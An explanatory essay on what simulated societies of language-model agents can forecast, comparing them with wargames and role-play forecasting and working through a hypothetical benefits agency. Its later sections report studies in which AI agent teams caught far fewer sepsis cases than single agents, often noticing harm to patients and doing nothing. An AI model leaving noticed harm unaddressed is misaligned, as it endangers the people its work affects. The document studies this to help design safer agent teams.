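# What simulated societies of language model agents can and cannot forecast about real deployments

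## Simulated societies and what they are asked to forecast

A simulated society is a computer experiment in which several language model agents interact over many steps in an artificial environment. A language model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that a program runs in a loop with memory and tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Researchers and companies have built simulated towns, markets, software firms, clinics and courts. Some of them want to understand how AI systems behave in groups, and some want a cheap substitute for human research subjects. Others want a forecast, and read the results as a warning of what AI will do when it is deployed in real institutions, with real people and real consequences. Military planners have argued for decades over a similar question, whether the results of a wargame show what would happen in a war.

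Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) started the genre in *Generative Agents* with a small town of 25 characters, all running on the model behind ChatGPT. They told one character that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters spread the invitation, asked one another on dates and turned up at the right time.

Later simulations range from three agents in a café to a million accounts on an imitation of Twitter/X or Reddit, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The largest simulations do not call the language model for every action, because the computing would cost too much.

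### How a simulated society works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A second program, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out any command in the output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can continue without human intervention.

The builder then configures each agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) lists five settings: the model, the role, the tools, the other agents it can reach, and the tasks it starts with. The paper's standard team has one project manager and eight programmers, and its job is to build a program that identifies intensive-care patients with sepsis. The role is a piece of text, called the role prompt, that describes the agent's responsibilities and comes before everything else the model reads. All nine agents run on the same model,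 so the manager differs from the programmers only in its prompt, tools and connections.

Each agent has its own conversation with the model and cannot see the others' reasoning. Agents exchange information through messages or files in a shared folder. So when the same mistake appears in two agents' work, either it spread through a message or file, or each agent made it separately.

Memory needs a design of its own, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next except the text that the harness supplies. In the 2023 town the harness stored each character's observations, actions and thoughts with a time stamp. When a character had to act, the harness ranked the stored items by a score,

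score = a × recency + b × relevance + c × importance,

where a, b and c are weights that the designer picks, and put the best-scoring items into the prompt. From time to time the model also condensed recent memories into more general conclusions, which joined the store. Van Duijn and colleagues set their students an exercise that shows how much hangs on this formula. Two baristas in a simulated café have matching personalities and the same moody manager, but for one of them the score has a fourth term, which favours emotionally charged memories and counts bad ones 1.5 times as heavily as good ones. Nothing else differs, and the agent's behaviour measurably shifts.

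Tools are the commands that the harness will carry out, such as sending a message, running code or booking an appointment. In the town built for *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), each agent has more than 120 tools. The environment supplies the result of each command. Sometimes the environment is a conventional program with fixed rules. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a clinic whose calendar is already full, so an agent that needs an urgent appointment for its patient has to displace someone else's routine one, then rebook and notify that person.

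In other simulations, another language model makes up the results of the agents' actions. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, does this with a game master, a role borrowed from tabletop role-playing games. The game master receives the agents' actions as English sentences. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes how it replies with sentences about what each agent now observes, keeps track of quantities and advances the clock. A designer can let the game master invent freely, hold it to hard-coded rules or choose something in between (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, 2025). Wargamers use the term "adjudicator" for the person, rulebook, program or model that decides what each action brings about.

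A simulation's designers also have to decide when each agent acts. Srinivasan and colleagues give each agent a queue. When a new task or a message from another agent joins the queue, the agent wakes, and the harness calls the model until the model ends its turn. The agent then goes idle again. The run stops when every queue is empty or time is up. Concordia offers sequential turns, which suit conversations; simultaneous moves, which suit markets; and free timing, which suits social media. The first version of Concordia, documented in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), had an option to process all the agents' turns concurrently, which made simulations much faster but often introduced inconsistencies into the story.

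When a simulation ends, the researchers have a log of messages, tool calls and files, usually far more than anyone wants to read. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each agent's transcript and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program as a whole. The model doing the reading can itself make mistakes. Still, the detail in a log is a large part of the method's appeal, because it can yield figures that would be hard to get from a real clinic. For example, Paliskara and colleagues looked at the urgent patients whom a team running on Claude Opus 5 failed to book in time, in scenarios where each patient's information arrived over several calls. In 57% of those cases, the agent that acted for the patient had every relevant fact when it took its last action, but the patient still had no appointment.

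### What an agent in a simulation represents

The programmers in the sepsis team are agents playing themselves. A company could give the same models the same kind of job tomorrow, so the simulation is a trial of the system the company would deploy.

Other simulated agents represent human beings. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define these simulations as the use of language models to generate data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) has language models play citizens who run into official obstacles, and *Law in Silico* (2025) has them play labourers, companies and the judge who hears their lawsuits.

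The same behaviour can be an error when an agent stands in for a person and a finding when the agent itself will be deployed. Developers train commercial models to be helpful and agreeable, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this may make them worse simulators, since their answers are more accommodating than people's. A simulated customer who gives in too easily misrepresents real customers, but a shop that sees its AI sales agent give in too easily has learned something useful if it plans to deploy that agent. The code alone doesn't show which case applies. The judge in *Law in Silico* stands in for a human judge, but a ministry that wanted to try out an AI judge could run much the same program and interpret the result differently.

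Simulations of institutions tend to contain both AI agents that play themselves and simulated people, because institutions serve people. In the clinic simulated by Paliskara and colleagues, between 17 and 52 agents play themselves, one for each caller, while the callers exist only as messages that the simulation delivers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which separate AI agents act for buyers and sellers. The agents are real products or close to it, while the consumers and businesses they represent are synthetic data.

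Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the people who build simulations by their aims, and argue that one scenario cannot serve all these aims equally well, so the designer has to choose. People who evaluate AI systems want standard scenarios, balanced starting positions and clear scores, while people who model a society want the closest possible likeness to it, however untidy. A third group wants good stories. This choice is awkward for an institution that wants to know what will happen when it deploys AI, because it would like a fair test of the agents and a faithful model of the public in the same run.

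### The case for society-scale experiments

AI changes a society in two stages. People first put agents with certain properties into certain positions, and the agents then interact with one another and with everybody else, possibly with large consequences. Safety research has concentrated on the properties of single agents, but the outcome also depends on how they interact. This is the main argument for experiments that approximate a whole society of AI systems. Advocates of these experiments doubt that mathematics alone can cover the interaction, because some effects appear only in large and detailed systems. An experiment can reveal such an effect, and theorists can then try to prove something about it in a simpler model. Armies have used wargames for this kind of exploration, and epidemiologists have used simulated populations. Experiments with language models have an advantage over both,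 because the experimenter can put the actual AI system into the simulation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the argument more urgent by predicting that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI and that others will run on agents alone. The company, which develops Claude, says people will learn what makes that go well "either deliberately and early" or, by default, after the agents are already at work. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports a related argument that only long runs in rich environments will show how groups of agents function in real workplaces.

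Advocates of society-scale experiments also acknowledge their weaknesses. Findings from short, simple runs may not carry over to real events, which are longer and more complicated. Limited computing power means experimenters can test only a small fraction of the possible starting conditions. Making a simulation more realistic can be dangerous if it means connecting capable agents to the open internet. The advocates also accept that most findings may be modest, such as "economies with this feature more often end up in that state", and that few may reveal dangers nobody had thought of before.

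Anthis and colleagues make the parallel case for stand-ins. Studies with human subjects are expensive, their samples are often skewed, and many people do not respond. A good simulation could let researchers pilot a large policy change or explore a course of events that never happened. Their most striking evidence is a test by Hewitt and others on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Anthis and colleagues also list five obstacles: too little variety in the answers, biased portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy, inner workings unlike a person's, and poor generalisation to situations outside existing research. The last is a serious problem for forecasting an AI deployment, because a deployment that has never happened lies outside existing research.

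Proponents therefore recommend only cautious uses today. Anthis and colleagues endorse the method for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. Van Duijn and colleagues would treat large social simulations as sources of hypotheses and as pre-tests, to be followed by field experiments. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks builders to specify the deployment conditions under which people should and should not trust a simulation's conclusions.

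### A benefits agency considers AI agents

Suppose a benefits agency plans to let 20 AI agents decide claims. Five human caseworkers will review decisions, and applicants can appeal. Before committing to the plan, the agency builds a simulation of the office.

The 20 simulated agents run on the model and role prompt that the agency intends to use, with tools for opening a claim file, checking an income record, writing a case note and issuing a decision. Because the designers invented the several thousand claim files in the environment, they know which claims deserve payment and can count every wrongful refusal. The real agency could do this only by reopening cases.

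The agency has less evidence that the simulated caseworkers and applicants behave like real ones. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) examines child welfare, where caseworkers discuss ambiguous cases in meetings with colleagues and supervisors, and finds that language models on their own do not replicate this way of deciding. The evidence on applicants is also limited, because the study of red tape compared its simulated citizens with human data on only one scenario, set in a university.

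The agency wants to know whether wrongful refusals can spread from agent to agent (a possibility claim), why they spread (a mechanism claim), whether a second review would make them rarer (a directional claim), and how many to expect per 10,000 claims (a rate claim).

It is hard to show that refusals have spread between agents, because twenty copies of one model may refuse the same kind of claim without any contact. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game together and started them all at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. The agency could therefore run the office twice, once with messages between the agents and once without, much as Paliskara and colleagues compare teams that can talk with silent ones. It would also have to close off the case notes, because the silent agents in the simulated clinic could still pass information through shared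 patient notes. If the same refusals persist when every channel is closed, the agents share a fault that did not spread between them.

Whether a second review improves safety is also an open question. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways for agents to review one another's work, and none reliably made a team as safe as a single agent working alone. Review by a human caseworker might work better, but the simulation includes only a stand-in for one.

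The number per 10,000 depends on everybody in the building. Say that the simulated agents wrongly refuse 3% of all claims, that 40% of the people affected appeal, and that half of those appeals succeed. Then 300 wrongful refusals occur and

10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 240

of them stand. If real applicants appeal only half as often as the stand-ins do, 270 stand, with no change in the AI agents whatever. The 3% is no firmer, since it comes from files that the designers wrote. Had they included more applicants with irregular incomes, and had the agents stumbled over those, the figure would have been higher before anyone appealed.

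## What a wargame can establish: discovery and prediction

Most wargamers would advise the benefits agency not to ask a game how many wrongful refusals to expect per 10,000 claims. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Elizabeth Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at the RAND Corporation's graduate school, offers a rule of thumb that people who commission games should choose another method if the answer they want is a number. This view has opponents, two of whom have collected data.

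The analyst Peter Perla defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no real forces, and in which players on opposing sides make decisions that affect events and respond to them. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, adopts this definition in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). He also excludes computer programs that run without human players, and meetings where people only discuss what they would do. Simulated societies are a borderline case because their players make decisions that affect events, as Perla requires, but are not human. Arguments about a wargame's problem or rules therefore apply to them more easily than arguments about its players.

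### The argument against prediction

Rubel's argument has four premises.

1. People gain knowledge by building simplified models, and a model is valid if it helps them to solve problems.
2. Most games concern the future, so their lessons are useful only if they hold in situations that have not yet arisen.
3. Decisions affect what happens in war, or there would be no point in any aid to decision. Some decisions are therefore better than others, and a commander who understands causes and effects will do better than one who guesses.
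4. Thousands of small accidents, which no single commander controls, also affect what happens. A good decision therefore cannot guarantee a good result.

Rubel concludes that a game can never be truly predictive, but he concedes in his third premise that valid knowledge helps a commander to choose and "is predictive to that extent".

The conclusion depends on taking "predict" to mean naming the result of one war with certainty, which accidents make impossible. Accidents also make it impossible to know whether a particular house will burn down next year, but insurers can still set premiums from the rate of fires across many houses. The argument therefore leaves open whether wargames, over many conflicts, pick the right outcome more often than guesswork or a rival method does.

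Rubel's other argument starts from the kind of problem war is. He takes the argument from John Hanley's 1991 dissertation *On Wargaming*, which grades problems by their indeterminacy, meaning what people do not know about the starting conditions or the effects of their actions. The last column of the table below applies the grades to the benefits agency.

| Grade of indeterminacy | What people do not know | Example in war | Example in the benefits agency |
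|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing important; a formula gives the answer | Whether a bridge will carry a tank | What the rules award to a household with a known income |
| Statistical | The starting conditions, though they know the statistics | Where a submarine is, given intelligence reports | How many of next month's applicants have irregular incomes, given past records |
| Stochastic | Which of several results an action will have | Whether a missile will hit a ship | Whether an agent that reads one file twice will decide it the same way |
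| Strategic | What the other players will choose | Which way an enemy fleet will turn | How advisers will word claims once they learn what the agents accept |
| Structural | Which factors matter, or how they work | Whether an offensive will make an enemy government negotiate | How courts, caseworkers and the press will treat decisions made by AI |

Hanley calls wargaming a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems, and Rubel puts warfare in general in the last row. A designer who doesn't know which factors matter will leave some of them out, perhaps without ever learning which. These omissions are a more serious obstacle to prediction than accidents, because replaying the game averages out the accidents but repeats the omissions.

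Knowledge from a game is therefore at best "indicative", in Rubel's word. It can point to things that might happen and to possible causal links, but applying it takes judgement. It can also be convincing but wrong. An artifact is a result that comes from the game's design rather than from the process the game represents. Sources of artifacts include players who take risks they would avoid with lives at stake, and disputed rulings by referees, as in the Japanese games before Midway and the US exercise Millennium Challenge.

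Some lessons from games need much less caution. In one homeland security game, officials of a state emergency agency learned that they had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. That rule also applied outside the game. Rubel also singles out games about command and control, in which staff officers in separate cells use communications equipment and military doctrine to run an imaginary war. Because the officers do real command work, he would treat observations of that work as experimental data, with the caveat that most games happen only once.

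In the agency's simulation, likewise, the 20 AI agents really read files and issue decisions, but the applicants are invented. Rubel's argument against prediction applies fully only to the invented applicants.

### What games discover

Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who ran crisis games for senior officials at MIT from the late 1950s, agreed in 1984 that games do not predict events. He thought they could indicate in detail how a situation might develop and, more importantly, why. He also noticed that every game starts with a prediction, because the designer has already decided what situation the players will face.

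The best-known reason for running wargames comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however careful or imaginative they are. In an exchange at RAND in 1964, he compared the problem to a drawing with a hidden face. The person who drew it cannot judge how hard the face is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. A game likewise relies on other people, by separating the players into two teams that cannot see each other's plans or information. Misunderstandings, bluffs and threats then arise that neither a single analyst nor a group working together could produce.

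Schelling's argument justifies games as a way to find possibilities, but gives no reason to think those possibilities are likely. Robert Levine, his opponent in the exchange, feared that players would confuse the possible with the likely. A scenario that people have spent a few days playing can seem more probable to them than the ones nobody played.

A discovery can also go unnoticed. Rubel describes a case in War on the Rocks' *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone*. After the Cold War, many US games set a strong American side against a much weaker opponent, such as Iran or North Korea. Players on the weaker side kept avoiding conventional battle and turned to politics and special forces instead. Rubel now sees this as early warning of operations like Russia's seizure of Crimea with unmarked soldiers and China's building of artificial islands. But he says he grasped the pattern's significance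 only recently, after those events. Planners could not have acted on the pattern until someone had picked it out from everything else that happened in the games.

The same modest view of the method appears in AI research. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) presents games between language models as a way to generate hypotheses and test theoretical intuitions, and says they cannot replace historical analysis, formal theory or experiments with people. Murphy (2017), a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in mathematics, is one dissenter on the military side. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* argues that games can supply data to test a hypothesis as well as suggest one, although no single game should be treated as the source of truth.

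### Role-play scored against real conflicts

The strongest evidence that games can predict comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who compared the results of games with what really happened. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, all participants received the same written description and list of possible decisions, including the one the parties had actually made. They used this material in three ways.

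Some people, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely, which Green calls unaided judgement. Green also wrote to 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and 21 of them sent usable forecasts.

The remaining participants acted the conflict out. Each received one role and read about it before reading about the situation. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Each group met and negotiated in character, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, until it reached a decision or ran out of time. That decision was the group's forecast. Most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the dispute.

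Role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and an expected 27% for picking from the lists at random. Commentators objected that other types of conflict might suit game theorists better, so Green looked up which types game theorists had tried to predict and added three conflicts that matched. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the percentage of correct forecasts for these three conflicts and for five of the original six.

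| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
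| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it had been no better than the game theorists, it would have had a 0.004 probability of beating them in all eight. The most common role-play result matched the real decision in seven of the conflicts. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts expected the game theorists to do better, with a median guess of 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

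Role-playing seems to predict well because the players interact, as Schelling's argument would suggest. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested whether seeing the conflict from each party's side was enough, by asking people to think through each party's position without acting it out. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, when chance was 28%. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. These results are a reason to try letting several language model agents negotiate instead of asking one model to imagine the negotiation, though the experiments tested only people.

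Green also describes a company that used such a game to prepare for a market that did not yet exist, which is closer to the position of an agency that plans to deploy AI. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator for the second time. To learn how the new market would behave, Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its own executives play the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A general manager of the company later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had hurt the company. This is one person's recollection of one success, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

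Critics have raised several objections to the experiments, and Armstrong (2002) replies to many of them in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. He is not a neutral judge, because he had run earlier experiments in the series and, with the editor's permission, had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. But he invites someone who believes in game theory to repeat the study.

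Researchers may choose conflicts with surprising endings, which would put anybody who relies on judgement at a disadvantage. Green checked for this and found that role-play removed 49% of the game theorists' errors in the four conflicts they had found easiest and 45% in the four they had found hardest, so its advantage does not come only from the surprising cases. Another objection is that the game theorists spent less than 40 minutes on each conflict on average and apparently built no formal models. Green accepts that the experiments test what game theorists know, not game theory itself.

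In the 2002 study, the game theorists beat role-play by 84% to 76% on one conflict, a drug company's decision about a product called Panalba. Armstrong removed this case because only the company's board was represented and the consumers were absent, so there was no interaction between the parties to simulate. Removing it lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. The reason is sensible, and Armstrong had suggested in 2001 that role-play was most suitable for interactions. But the exclusion limits the claim of role-play's advantage to conflicts in which parties with different interests deal with one another directly.

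The comparison methods were also weak. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, includes a better one, structured analogies, in which forecasters work systematically from similar past conflicts. Its forecasts were right 45% of the time. Role-play was still more accurate, but by 17 percentage points instead of 31.

A deeper problem is that, for six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. The players therefore had to reach one of a few outcomes that somebody had already thought of, including the right one. Schelling's reason for playing games was that the right outcome may be missing from everybody's list. Even with hindsight, the lists were imperfect. In three of the conflicts, most of the five raters found no option that fully matched the real decision.

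Despite these limits, the results refute the general claim that games cannot predict. When a few parties disputed a decision with a handful of known options, an hour of role-play by students was right about twice as often as either experts or guesswork. The results also count against Bloomfield's belief that a game is only as realistic as its players are knowledgeable. Perhaps students did well because a pay dispute calls for ordinary human reactions, which they have. The agency's question is much less like a pay dispute, because it concerns thousands of decisions over months and its answer can't be chosen from a short list of outcomes.

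### The Pacific war and Hurricane Katrina

Wargamers usually cite the US Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s as their greatest success. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that nothing in the Pacific war had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks near its end, in which Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into ships. Murphy thinks this is only a slight exaggeration.

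Nimitz's remark is plausible as a claim about discovery, because officers played these games for two decades and most of what can happen in a naval war could have come up in at least one of them. It is much weaker as evidence of prediction. Nimitz counted only the surprises of the war, not the events that happened in games but never at sea, so nobody can calculate a hit rate like Green's from his remark. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, finds that many professional games turn out to have contained major errors, but that such games can still be useful. The kamikaze exception fits Schelling's point and also shows a limit to his remedy, since a second team of players widens the search only to what its members can think of.

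One result of the naval games was more specific. They showed repeatedly that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines and defeat Japan would need bases in the islands along the way, the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls. Many officers preferred to sail straight from Hawaii, and according to Rubel the navy took many years to abandon that idea fully. Supply was the reason the games gave for preferring one plan to the other, and a game can represent distance and fuel far more accurately than the mood of a government.

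The usual example of failure is an exercise that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency held in July 2004. In its scenario, called Hurricane Pam, a powerful storm flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) contrasts this game with the naval ones because it did not seem to help the agency respond to Katrina.

The exercise predicted the flood correctly, but its designers had put the storm into the scenario. The flood was therefore the kind of prediction that Bloomfield noticed, one made before anybody played. The players could only learn what would follow from it, such as which parts of the response would break down. Perla and McGrady judge games by whether they prepare the people who play them, so by their standard a game can be accurate and still fail. Contact Energy had the same experience with its simulated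 electricity market.

### Four kinds of claim

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the four kinds of claim the agency hopes to make. Rubel's word "indicative" covers possibility claims (that something can happen) and mechanism claims (why it happens). His concession extends to directional claims, since a commander who chooses well between two plans must have some idea which will do better. Bartels's warning is about rate claims. In a problem like the agency's, each kind generally needs more evidence than the one before.

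One sound run is enough to show that an outcome is possible. Suppose one of the agency's agents wrongly writes in a case note that an applicant has hidden income, and a second agent reads the note and refuses the applicant's next claim. If the real office will use the same model and prompts and let agents read one another's notes, wrongful refusals can spread there too. It matters little that the applicant is invented, so long as real files could contain the same facts. Finding no such case would prove far less, because the designers may never have created the conditions for it.

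Establishing a mechanism requires an intervention as well as an example. Rubel recommends a procedure that the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used on real campaigns: establish the facts, trace effects back to their causes and evaluate the means that the commanders chose. Historians can't rerun a campaign, but the designers of a simulation can change the suspected cause and run it again. The agency could restore the run to the moment before the second agent opened the note, delete the false sentence and let the agent decide again. It should repeat the run many times with and without the sentence, because the agent may not decide the same way twice. If refusals are common with the sentence and rare without it, the sentence caused them. The agent's explanation of its decision would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have refused the claim without the sentence too.

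For a directional claim, the agency must compare two arrangements that differ in one respect, and the result must survive whatever the simulation gets wrong. Take the question of whether a second review makes wrongful refusals rarer. Without review, let the agents wrongly refuse a share r of claims. With review they may become less careful, because they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes, so let the share rise to s. If the reviewer corrects a share c of the mistakes, review helps when

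s × (1 − c) < r, which is the same as c > 1 − r/s.

With r at 3% and s at 4%, the reviewer has to correct more than a quarter of the mistakes. The agency only needs to know whether c is above 25%. Some errors in the simulation also cancel out. For example, if the invented files are too difficult and double both r and s, the threshold stays at 25%.

Errors that affect only one of the two arrangements do not cancel. If the simulated caseworker corrects 40% of mistakes, review reduces wrongful refusals from 3% to 2.4%. If real caseworkers are busier and correct only 20%, review increases wrongful refusals to 3.2%, and the agency was advised to choose the worse arrangement. Rubel saw something similar in a large Naval War College game in 2000. Its official report praised fast, networked command, which had brought the American side a crushing victory. But the officers could strike first only because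 a small group of experts, playing the national leadership, made quick and aggressive decisions under pressure from the game's directors. Rubel thought this was so unrealistic that it invalidated the conclusion.

A claim about how often something happens needs the right mix of cases and realistic behaviour from everyone who affects the total. The claim also needs a record of earlier forecasts scored against real outcomes, because nobody can confirm all of this by inspecting the simulation. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. The contract was cancelled. The role-play figure was the more useful warning, but one negotiation cannot show whether the true chance was 42%, 60% or 90%. To find out, somebody would have to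 collect many forecasts of about 42% and count how many came true.

Green's experiments provide part of such a record for people role-playing short disputes. The benefits agency has none for its simulated office. It could start one by writing down the simulation's forecast for a small pilot and a simple rival forecast, such as the rate at which its human caseworkers wrongly refuse claims today. After the pilot, it could check which forecast was closer to the result.

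Some rates are much easier to obtain, because the question belongs to one of Hanley's lower grades. If the agency wants to know how often its agents refuse a particular file, it can give them the file 1,000 times and count the refusals. If the test uses the same model, prompt and tools as the real office, the refusal rate should be close to the office's rate for that file. The agency would then have to check its own records to see how many applicants send in similar files.

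## Finding failures before deployment

The benefits agency needs a reason to pick a particular file before it can count how often its agents refuse that file. It also wants the simulation to reveal problems that nobody suspected, which is the task most wargamers recommend games for.

### What counts as a discovery

A discovery is a claim about what can happen or how it happens that a run supports and that the designers did not write into the setup. If a role prompt tells an agent to meet its quota at any cost and the agent then cuts corners, the designers have learned little because they wrote that result into the prompt.

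*Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) describes a RAND game about a conflict in space. The team had drafted a model of how the conflict might escalate, and before paying to program it, they asked experts to play out the conflict by hand. As the team expected, players became more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage. But players also took actions simply to signal their intentions, and the team added such actions to the model, which had none.

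The confirmed suspicion is in one way the more reliable result, because the team had said in advance what it was looking for. Anyone who reads a long enough log will find something odd, so Bartels treats a surprise as a hypothesis to check against an opponent's doctrine and past behaviour or against a wider sample of experts.

Brainstorming also produces claims that nobody wrote into the setup, but no simulation run supports them. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested how well language models brainstorm. They chose four products: a companion chatbot, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want an assisted death with providers. For each product, six simulated participants listed the immediate consequences, then the consequences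 of those, then the effects on society. Each participant was a language model given a one-word attitude, such as "alarmed" or "curious", and none saw another's answers.

An average run produced 27 to 47 risks, depending on the product, after the researchers removed benefits and duplicates. Without AI, experts doing the same exercise produced 7 to 17 risks per product, and laypeople produced 14 to 20. Experts with AI assistance produced 23 to 32. Other experts, who did not know where each risk came from, judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, meaning they would affect society widely. For people working without AI, the share was usually between 12% and 43%. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which gave the simulated participants a definition of a systemic consequence. The raters judged the risks from people to be less novel but more likely and more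 severe.

One item on the griefbot list is "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". No simulated court received a lawsuit, so the only support for this claim is that the raters found it plausible. Such lists are useful as suspicions to test, but they are incomplete. Seven senior specialists who reviewed the lists for the three less mature products added 19 risks, including that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no school or police officer would ever hear of it.

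### From a bad result to its cause

When simulated agents do the work, the log can provide evidence that a list lacks. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for the cause of this gap in two of the tasks where it was known to occur.

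In the sepsis task, the finished program decides whether to treat or discharge each of 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of the cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs

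(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient,

while a program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14. The agents therefore have to trade lives against money, and the researchers compared the choices of teams and single agents over about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two remaining models. On the other task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that had tested its agents on only one of these tasks would have badly misjudged the gap on the other.

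The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help when other people are present. Each programmer in the team writes one module. It may never run the whole program, and if it notices that patients are being missed, it may leave the problem to another team member. To test this, they had a model label three behaviours in each run's logs, then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after adjusting for them.

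| Behaviours adjusted for | Single agent's remaining advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 |
| Any agent tested the whole program | 18.4 |
| The above, and any agent noticed harm to patients | 16.8 |
| All of the above, and any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 |

Together the three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84% of the gap. The largest drop comes with the last behaviour, which suggests that agents often noticed the harm but did nothing about it.

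An adjustment like this shows only that the behaviours and the scores are correlated. The labels may also be unreliable, because the model that assigned them knew each run's final score, though it was told not to reason backwards from it. Changing the team gives better evidence. When the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to edit any file, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points. A written safety specification alone raised it by 15 points but hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious about its own module. The two together raised the share by 32 points.

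For the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The evidence that diffusion of responsibility helps explain the gap is therefore strong in one task and weak in the other, and all the models were versions of Claude. In ten further consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's score.

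The designers made the goals incompatible and prevented programmers in the standard team from messaging one another. But they did not prompt any agent to ignore harm, and adding a group chat did not reliably close the gap.

In those teams, every agent had the same goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different users, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They compared teams with one agent per user to a single agent serving all users. The table shows results for three of their four environments. The computing and software figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are percentages of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

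| What the users share | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night's computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing machines before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| A full clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

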